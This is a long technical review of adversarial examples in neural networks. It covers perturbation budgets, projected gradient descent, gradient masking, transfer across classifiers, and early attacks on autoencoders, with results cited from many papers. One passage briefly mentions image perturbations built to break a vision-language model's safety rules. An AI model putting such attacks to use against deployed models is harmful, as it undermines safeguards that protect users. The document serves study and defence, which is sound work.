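# Are adversarial examples a general weakness of neural networks? The evidence from classifiers and generative models

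## What an adversarial example is, and four meanings of "general"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong output, though a person would judge the input as before. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. Researchers first reported the effect in deep image classifiers in 2013 and have since looked for it in most other kinds of network. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked networks that produce images, and took their success as support for the hypothesis that adversarial examples are a general phenomenon. "General" can mean at least four things, which need different evidence.

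Researchers also use "adversarial example" in different senses. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and adopted a broad one that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This would include an image of pure noise designed to make a classifier confidently label it a panda. The narrower sense, a small change to a real input, suits the question of generality better because a person can still tell what the right output would have been.

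### The optimisation problem and the budget

Here f is the classifier, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the x′ nearest to x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the nearest x′ such that f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder and sometimes more informative. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, including many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing one breed to another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) remarks that a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman may not mean much.

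Most tests turn the problem round. They fix the largest change the attacker may make, the perturbation budget ε, and search inside it for the input with the highest loss L, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The same scheme extends to networks that output images. For a network G that reconstructs its input, Kos and colleagues look for the x′ closest to the original input whose reconstruction G(x′) belongs to a class the attacker chose. A separate classifier or a human reviewer judges which class the reconstruction belongs to.

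The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of them. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and the ImageNet budget at 4/255 in L-infinity. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows every value to move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different changes. Moving every value by eight steps gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget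 allows an attacker to move one colour value by half its range if the others stay the same, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

These numbers are conventions, meant to be small enough that the true label cannot change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors can identify images perturbed that much almost perfectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend them because they are well defined and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

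### Projected gradient descent

Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel of the input, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The standard form of this search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the usual test. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

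1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and clip the result to the legal range of pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the worst result.

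In symbols, with Π for the projection,

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k), y)) )

For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its signs in step 3. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a typical recent setting of 20 rounds, a step size of ε/4 and three random starts. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

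A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on how many rounds the attack runs. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

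A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under any attack within the budget. Testing with an attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and the two bounds can be far apart. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 41.99% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. A verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds could prove nothing for any of the first ten images. A second network, trained to make such proofs easier, scored 36.69% under attack and 35.84% by proof, so the bounds on its robust accuracy are less than one percentage point apart.

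### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

PGD as described is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. An attacker without that knowledge can query the model, or can try a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on another network in the hope that it also works on the target. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular model or defence under test. Against the network of Mądry and colleagues, seven rounds of PGD left 50.0% accuracy with white-box access, 64.2% with perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with perturbations computed on a copy with ordinary training. Testing only with the last of these would have made the network look almost invulnerable.

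White-box attacks can also mislead because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to the attacker and the model looks robust when it is only hard to search. Some defences cause this by design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses one that keeps only the largest few activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which activations are kept, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point carries no information about the loss a short distance away. Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers trained on images from paper ballots gave such confident outputs that their gradients were rounded to exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic, and that a different loss function made the attack work again.

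Carlini and colleagues note that masking may make the search fail without reducing the space of adversarial perturbations. If one component of a defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can get around this by running the forward pass normally and substituting a smooth approximation of that component when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Using this and related methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which their designers had tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented all thirteen.

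*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 published models with the same settings, without customizing the attack for each model. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and by more than 10% for thirteen.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient search found none. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows the difference between masking and real robustness in defences that pass an image through a compression model before classifying it. With one such model, robust accuracy was high against attacks that used the defence's own gradients but collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used approximated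 gradients. With another, attacks that used the true gradients were the strongest or close to it, and much of the robustness survived.

### The kinds of network, and what an attacker can change

A discriminative classifier, the usual kind, maps an input x directly to a probability for each label y. A generative classifier models p(x|y), how likely the input would be under each label. It then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying p(x|y) by the label's prior probability p(y) and picking the label with the largest product. The attacker changes x in both cases. Against a generative classifier, the attacker tries to make the product for a wrong label larger than the product for the right one.

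Generative models more broadly represent the distribution of some data or sample from it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does so with two networks. The encoder turns an input into a distribution q(z|x) over latent codes z, which are short internal vectors, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Kos and colleagues used codes of 50 numbers for handwritten digits of 784 pixels. Training maximises the evidence lower bound,

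E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where the expectation runs over codes drawn from q(z|x), and p(z) is a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. The whole expression never exceeds log p(x), the log-likelihood of the input, hence the name. An attacker changes the image that enters the encoder and wants the decoder to produce something else.

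A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random latent codes into images, against a discriminator, which separates generated images from real ones. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. A plain GAN has no encoder, so someone attacking the generator can alter only the latent code. The definition of an adversarial example fits this case poorly, because people have no view about what a random vector should depict. Calling an output wrong therefore requires another standard, such as whether the image is unlike anything in the training data. A VAE-GAN is a VAE whose training measures reconstruction error through a discriminator.

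A normalizing flow is a network that maps inputs invertibly to latent codes of the same size. Because the map is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives an exact likelihood, log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|. The attacker can alter the latent code, or alter the image to make its likelihood much higher or lower.

A diffusion model is trained on images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise added, and it learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. An attacker could target the starting noise, the text prompt, or any picture that a user supplies for editing.

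An autoregressive model produces data one piece at a time and assigns each piece a probability given the pieces before it. Language models do this with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can change the prompt and, in a vision-language model, also an image. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, so a budget has to count the characters or tokens that the attacker changes or adds, and a reader can often see these changes.

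### Four claims

Existence is the claim that typical inputs to a trained network of a given kind lie close to a failure. The claim is empty unless it specifies how close. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels and some points next to it, and an attacker with no limit can replace a cat with a dog. The limit has to be well below the change needed for that replacement. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image a uniform grey. Decoders raise a similar problem, because any decoder that is not constant will change its output for some change of input. A decoder's failure therefore has to mean a change in output far out of proportion to the change in input.

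The word "typical" also matters. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary. Ordinary test errors fell near that boundary, on images that people also find hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. For some data, this follows from geometry alone. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that, for data on high-dimensional spheres, any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of points must have errors near most of the others, wherever those errors are.

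A counterexample to existence would be an accurate network with a proof that most inputs have no adversarial example within a reasonable budget. Melis and colleagues give one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They prove robustness for 93.98% of test images at a budget of 0.3, with a network that classifies 98.85% correctly. So neural networks need not fail on MNIST, although ordinary training still produces ones that do. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the best proved figure in their comparison is 40.39%, from a network that classifies barely 55% of unaltered images correctly.

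Findability is the claim that gradient search locates these failures with little computation. The existence of the failures does not imply that they are easy to find. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so the success of a few dozen gradient steps is an empirical fact about trained networks. Refuting the claim would require a network for which a computationally intensive method, such as exhaustive verification, shows that typical inputs have adversarial examples nearby, while well-designed adaptive gradient attacks consistently fail to find them. A defence that fails as soon as the attacker uses a better gradient does not refute the claim.

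Transfer is the claim that one perturbation fools different architectures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on public image encoders and misled commercial models whose weights they had never seen, though they found that image perturbations meant to break a model's safety rules transfer unreliably. A possible counterexample is the object detector EMS-YOLO in *Fluently Lying* (2026), where white-box attacks had extreme effects and perturbations transferred from other models had none, but this evidence comes from one detector on one dataset.

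The strongest claim, common cause, is that a single mechanism explains all the cases. A network that has adversarial examples without the proposed mechanism would refute the claim for that mechanism. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trace vulnerability to networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. They describe this as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, so they do not claim a common cause. Their synthetic experiments also show that a shared mechanism does not guarantee transfer. All the networks had the same mechanism, but perturbations transferred between them only 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, compared with 98% when the arrangements converged.

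## Image classifiers, 2013 to 2016: one weakness in many designs

Early experiments on deep image classifiers tested whether adversarial examples came from defects specific to each network, left by chance details of its training. If so, a perturbation computed for one network should have little effect on another. Researchers fed the same altered images to several networks, and later to classifiers that are not neural networks.

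### The first transfer measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a targeted attack. Finding the smallest perturbation r that makes the network give an image x the wrong label l is hard to do exactly, so they minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. The constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation, and they searched over it for the smallest perturbation that still worked. They attacked small networks trained on MNIST, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images without labels, with a car detector added on top. The search found a barely visible adversarial example for every image they tried. Over 64 AlexNet examples the average distortion was 0.0065 on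 a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

To measure transfer, they distorted the MNIST training images just enough to bring one model's accuracy to zero, then tested the other models on those distorted images. The table shows four of their six models. Each entry is the percentage of images that the model in that column got wrong. The size is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

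| Perturbation computed for | Size | Linear classifier | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.062 | 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 100-100 network | 0.058 | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200 network | 0.065 | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 0.086 | 23.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

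The networks in the middle columns have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units. The linear classifier has no hidden layer, and it got 6.7% of the training images wrong even without distortion. Most of the transfer rates are low, but nearly all are well above the error rate from random noise, even though the noise was larger than any perturbation in the table.

The table leaves out two linear classifiers with heavier penalties on large weights. Perturbations computed for one of them fooled the linear classifier in the table 87.1% of the time, the highest transfer rate in the experiment. They also fooled the 100-100 network 35.9% of the time, while noise of the same size (0.1) never fooled it. The other model's penalty was so heavy that it misclassified 21.2% of the training images before any attack. Its error rates of 21% to 25% under perturbations computed for the three networks are therefore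 hardly evidence of transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues then split the MNIST training set into two non-overlapping halves. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other only 5.1% to 8.2% of the time, against 2.2% to 2.6% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction, the rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. One likely reason is that the original attack stops once the image crosses the first network's decision boundary. A second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify that image correctly, and a longer step in the same direction carries the image across both boundaries.

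These experiments weaken the idea that adversarial examples come only from defects specific to each network, since networks with no training images in common failed in related directions, but they did not explain why. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near almost every test image. This would explain why they are widespread yet rarely seen, but not why two networks share them.

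### The linearity argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear classifier computes a score, or logit, w·x from an input x and weights w. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most with η = ε · sign(w), which increases inputs with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The same limit on each pixel therefore allows a larger change in the score when the image has more pixels.

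A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is the usual 8/255, or about 0.0314. The aligned perturbation moves the logit by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change is zero, and one standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

The aligned perturbation is about 55 (√3,072) times as strong as a typical random-sign perturbation, although both change every pixel by the same amount. In a two-class logistic regression, a shift of 0.96 multiplies the odds of the wrong class by about 2.6, which is enough to overturn any correct prediction made with less than about 72% confidence. To match that shift, a typical random-sign perturbation would have to change each pixel by 1.7 times its entire range. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for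 ImageNet classifiers, the aligned perturbation is about 388 times as strong as a typical random one.

Accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to robustness against adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of MNIST digits right under Gaussian noise so strong that people could hardly read them, while adversarial perturbations less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Training on random noise does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of ±ε at every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples.

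The argument is exact only for linear models. To extend it to deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose nearly linear components because they make training easier. A rectified linear unit, for instance, passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network is close to linear around an image, the gradient of its loss J plays the part of the weights, and the best perturbation is approximately

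η = ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image, where the L-BFGS attack needed a whole optimisation.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error with ε = 0.1. This ε is not directly comparable with 8/255 because preprocessing had changed the images' scale.

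An attack as crude as FGSM would be unlikely to work this well if the loss curved sharply within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues also followed single images along the FGSM direction and found that the logits changed almost linearly and that the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. At least along this direction, adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than being scattered points like the rational numbers on a number line.

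However, linear components do not make vulnerability inevitable. A network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels, which a linear classifier cannot do. When Goodfellow and colleagues included FGSM examples in training, a maxout network's error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. FGSM is a one-step attack, so 17.9% is only a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause. Even so, ordinary training seems at least as responsible for the vulnerability as the linear components, and researchers have since proposed several other causes.

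### Why a linear account predicts transfer

Suppose a second linear model has weights of the same size as the first, with matching signs at 60% of the pixels. A perturbation aligned with the first model moves the second model's logit in the attacker's intended direction at those pixels and in the opposite direction at the other 40%. The net shift is a fifth of the full amount, or about 0.19. This is eleven times the standard deviation of the shift from a perturbation with random signs, so a modest resemblance between models is enough for noticeable transfer.

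Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained on the same task resemble each other because they generalise, learning similar weights from different samples of the same data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s, whose weights look alike.

If that is right, different models should misclassify the same images and give them the same wrong labels. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested a linear softmax classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The team concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transferred errors but not all of them.

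"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two possible defenses. The first was to average many networks, which might help if each had different weaknesses. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, still misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed against just one member. The second was to use a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to separate them, since such a model might resist attack. A deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that could also classify digits with 0.88% error, had 97.5% error under attack. This result came three years before Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs, and it showed that generative training alone does not protect a classifier.

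### Did radial basis function networks resist?

Goodfellow and colleagues named one exception. A radial basis function (RBF) network classifies an input by its distance from a stored centre. Its confidence can be high only near that centre and falls towards zero farther away, whereas a linear model's confidence keeps growing as an input moves in a favoured direction. They called RBF networks "naturally immune", but only in the sense that the networks' wrong answers have low confidence.

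Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. The network therefore has many adversarial examples by the usual definition, and it resists them only if users discard its low-confidence answers.

The RBF network did better at detecting strange inputs. On 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, it never gave any digit a probability above 0.5, while an ordinary maxout network did so 98.35% of the time. But the RBF network was less accurate, because RBF units tolerate little variation in their inputs and so generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with quadratic units, every version that resisted attack also had a high error on its training set. The RBF result fits the linearity argument, since a much less linear model failed less often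 and less confidently, but these experiments did not produce an accurate classifier without adversarial examples.

### Beyond neural networks

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to five techniques on MNIST: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The linear SVMs they used separate classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns no weights and assigns an image the label of the most similar training image.

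Some of these models lack usable gradients, so the attacks differed. FGSM was the attack on the deep network, logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour rule. The attack on the SVM moved the image at right angles to the decision boundary. The attack on the decision tree searched for a nearby leaf with a different label and changed only the pixels that decide between the two leaves.

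They first compared models of the same kind, each trained on one of five separate sets of 10,000 images. Adversarial examples made for one logistic regression fooled another more than 94% of the time, and those made for one deep network fooled another at least 49% of the time. Adversarial examples transferred less often between SVMs, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers.

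In the second comparison, each attack faced classifiers of every kind, and the results were very uneven:

| Classifier under test | Perturbations computed for | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| Decision tree | Range over all techniques | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Deep network | Range over all techniques | 0.82% to 38.27% |
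| Majority vote of all five | Logistic regression | 44.14% |

Papernot and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour classifier, like the deep network, was comparatively resistant to adversarial examples crafted on other types of model. These rates should be interpreted cautiously because the comparison doesn't include random noise. The FGSM attacks could change each pixel by a quarter of its range, and noise of that size might by itself make a tree that depends on a few pixel thresholds misclassify images. The tree attack's perturbations were about a tenth the size of the others on average, which puts the tree at a disadvantage as a source of transferable examples.

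They also attacked image classifiers that they had trained through commercial services run by Amazon and Google, without knowing which technique either service used. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression to imitate the answers, and used it to compute FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of these examples wrong and Google's got 88.94% wrong. They later learned from Amazon's documentation that its service also used logistic regression, which helps explain the higher figure.

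These results counted against any cause found only in deep networks. Logistic regression has no depth, hidden layers or extreme nonlinearity, yet it fails just as badly, so none of these can be necessary for adversarial examples. In the cross-technique comparison, the deep network was the hardest to fool with transferred examples. However, the results do not show that all these classifiers fail for the same reason. The linearity argument depends on thousands of small changes adding up, while the attack on the decision tree succeeds by changing a handful of pixels used in the tree's decision. These mechanisms look quite different, so adversarial examples could be widespread without having a common cause.

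### Two results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested transfer on less familiar models, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) asked whether hand-designed image features would filter out perturbations computed on a neural network. They used histograms of oriented gradients, which divide a picture into cells and record how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. One might expect such a coarse summary to lose small pixel changes.

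They computed attacks on VGG16, a convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 images, and tested the altered images on nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and two kinds of SVM that took only the histograms as input. With FGSM at 4/255, these classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy, depending on the classifier and histogram settings. AlexNet lost 14.4% when tested on images altered to attack the same VGG16 network. FGSM, which takes a single step, reduced the histogram classifiers' accuracy more than ten steps of PGD did in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting, possibly because PGD fits its perturbation more closely to peculiarities of VGG16.

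Adversarial transfer may not have caused all of this loss. The attacked images came from the classifiers' training set. One SVM scored 74.3% on the unaltered images but only 33.4% in cross-validation, which tests a model on images held out of its training. Much of its original accuracy therefore came from memorizing the images, and any small change to them might have reduced it. A control with random noise would have separated this effect from adversarial transfer, but Hsain and colleagues report none. They also report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at a budget of 8/255. For a photograph of ordinary brightness, a change within that budget should leave the similarity above 0.99, so either the real changes were larger or the figure describes something other than raw pixels.

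In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues studied neural operators, networks that predict a whole physical field from the conditions at its boundary. Theirs took 102 inputs describing a heat exchanger (the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flow at 100 points along the wall) and predicted pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. They used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, to choose up to ten inputs and replace them with values within one standard deviation of the training average. They counted an attack as successful if the prediction changed by more than 30%.

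When the search changed a single input, it succeeded on 8.6% to 24.5% of test cases, depending on which of four network designs it attacked. When it changed ten inputs, it succeeded on 29.6% to 100%. Random replacements never succeeded on more than 8.7% of cases. Roy and colleagues also tried single-input attacks made for one design on the others, and these succeeded 2.1% to 36.4% of the time.

Low transfer of this kind is compatible with every model having adversarial examples. In the linear example, if the weights of two models agree in sign at exactly half the pixels, the perturbation aligned with one model leaves the other's logit unchanged, but an attack aligned with either model would still move that model's logit by 0.96. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, likewise cites experiments suggesting that models can have adversarial examples without sharing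 them. Among the neural operators, S-DeepONet is the clearest case. In the transfer test, single-input attacks computed for it succeeded 83% of the time on it and at most 6.4% of the time on the other three designs. Attacks that changed three inputs succeeded against it on 94.5% of test cases.

The other transfer rates are much weaker evidence. Attacks computed for the remaining three designs worked only 9.1% to 12.5% of the time on the network they were computed for, and sometimes worked more often on other networks, so a low rate on another network cannot show that the weakness belongs to one design. The percentages could also come from as few as 8, 11 and 17 attacks on the three designs. The study also counts any large change from the original prediction as an error, without computing what the fluid would do under the altered conditions. Changing the inlet speed changes the true flow too,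 so some of the predictions counted as errors may be partly correct.

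## The first attacks on VAEs and VAE-GANs, 2016 to 2017

To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to raise one score above the others, but an autoencoder outputs a whole picture, which it rebuilds from a latent code of its input. In 2016 and 2017, two teams working at about the same time tested whether a small change to the input could make an autoencoder rebuild a different picture chosen by the attacker. They used similar methods, both adapted from an attack on the hidden layers of classifiers. One team concluded that autoencoders resist attack much better than classifiers do, while the other, Kos and colleagues, concluded that adversarial examples are a general phenomenon.

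### Matching one image's hidden activations to another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, left the label out of the attack altogether. They took a source image s and an unrelated guide image g, chose a layer k of the network, and looked for the image x′ that solves

minimise ‖φ_k(x′) − φ_k(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − s‖∞ ≤ δ

where φ_k(x) is the vector of activations that x produces at layer k. For most experiments δ was 10 of the 255 steps in an image file, which left almost no visible trace.

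Sabour and colleagues mainly attacked CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier closely related to AlexNet, and in particular its layer of 4,096 units just before the class scores. Over 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label 95% of the time. The hidden activations were also close. In 71% of 100 pairs, the three training images with activations nearest to the altered image's were also the three nearest to the guide's. When they reconstructed pictures from the altered image's activations in the upper layers, the pictures looked like the guide. An autoencoder's decoder also builds a picture from internal activations, so the same attack might work on autoencoders.

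Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. If so, an attack computed on a linear approximation of the network should work about as well as one computed on the network itself. Sabour and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations φ(x′) with φ(s) + J(x′ − s), where J is the matrix of derivatives at the source image s. Attacks on this approximation always left the activations at least 80% as far from the guide's as they were originally. Attacks on the real network cut the distance to half or less, even at an early convolutional layer, if δ was large enough. The linearity argument therefore does not readily explain this kind of attack.

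They also attacked copies of CaffeNet with random weights. With δ = 10, the attack reduced the distance to 12% of its original value in both the trained network and one with random orthonormal weights, and to 26% in one with ordinary random weights. These results suggest that the architecture alone can make hidden activations easy to steer, although the attacked inputs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because an untrained network gives no correct answers for an attack to change.

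On average, other networks also misclassified 54% of the images that the attack made for one network, but usually not as the guide's class. The attack often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless Sabour and colleagues raised δ until traces of the guide became visible. The first attacks on autoencoders mostly used these kinds of images.

### A straight-line trade-off

In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) attacked VAEs trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. The latent codes had 20 numbers for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. For comparison, they attacked ordinary autoencoders, which map each image to a single code instead of a distribution over codes.

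They began with an output attack, which minimises the distance between the reconstruction and the target picture. It only blurred the reconstruction. They then turned to the latent code and looked for the distortion d that solves

minimise Δ(z_a, z_t) + C‖d‖

while keeping every pixel of x + d within the legal range. Here z_a is the code of the altered image, z_t is the code of the target image, and C sets the price of distortion. For ordinary autoencoders, Δ was the L2 distance. A VAE's encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, so for VAEs they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for such distributions is

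Σ [ log(σ_t/σ_a) + (σ_a² + (μ_a − μ_t)²) / 2σ_t² − ½ ]

with the sum running over coordinates. The divergence measures each gap between means in units of the target's spread. Coordinates that the encoder fixes precisely therefore count for more than coordinates it leaves vague.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, so the attacker can search for the smallest distortion that does this. Reconstructions have no such threshold, so Tabacof and colleagues plotted how close the reconstruction came to the target against how much the input had changed. They ran the attack on 25 random pairs of original and target images, using 100 values of C between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰ for each pair. They scaled the input distortion so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the full distance between the original and the target.

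Distortions of the size that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. As the distortion grew, the reconstruction moved toward the target nearly in proportion, until the altered image's code matched the target's and the curve levelled off. The team had hoped for a sudden drop in the distance to the target but found none. By tuning C by hand, they could find cases in which the input still resembled the original and the output resembled the target, but they judged autoencoders "much more robust" than classifiers. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST were much more resistant than those trained on SVHN.

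The slope of the line measures a model's weakness, so a straight line alone does not show that the model is robust. If an autoencoder copied its input perfectly, an attacker would have to move the input a tenth of the way to the target to move the output a tenth of the way. The output would reach the target only at a distortion of 1, when the input had become the target. This would also give a straight line, and no faithful autoencoder can do better. In the experiments, every curve levelled off well before 1, so the attacker always needed less distortion than this.

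### The same line inside classifiers

Tabacof and colleagues ran the same procedure on classifiers. When they plotted the probability of the target class against distortion, the curve had a jump that the autoencoder curves lacked. When they plotted the logit of that probability, log(p/(1 − p)), they got a straight line, as they had with the autoencoders.

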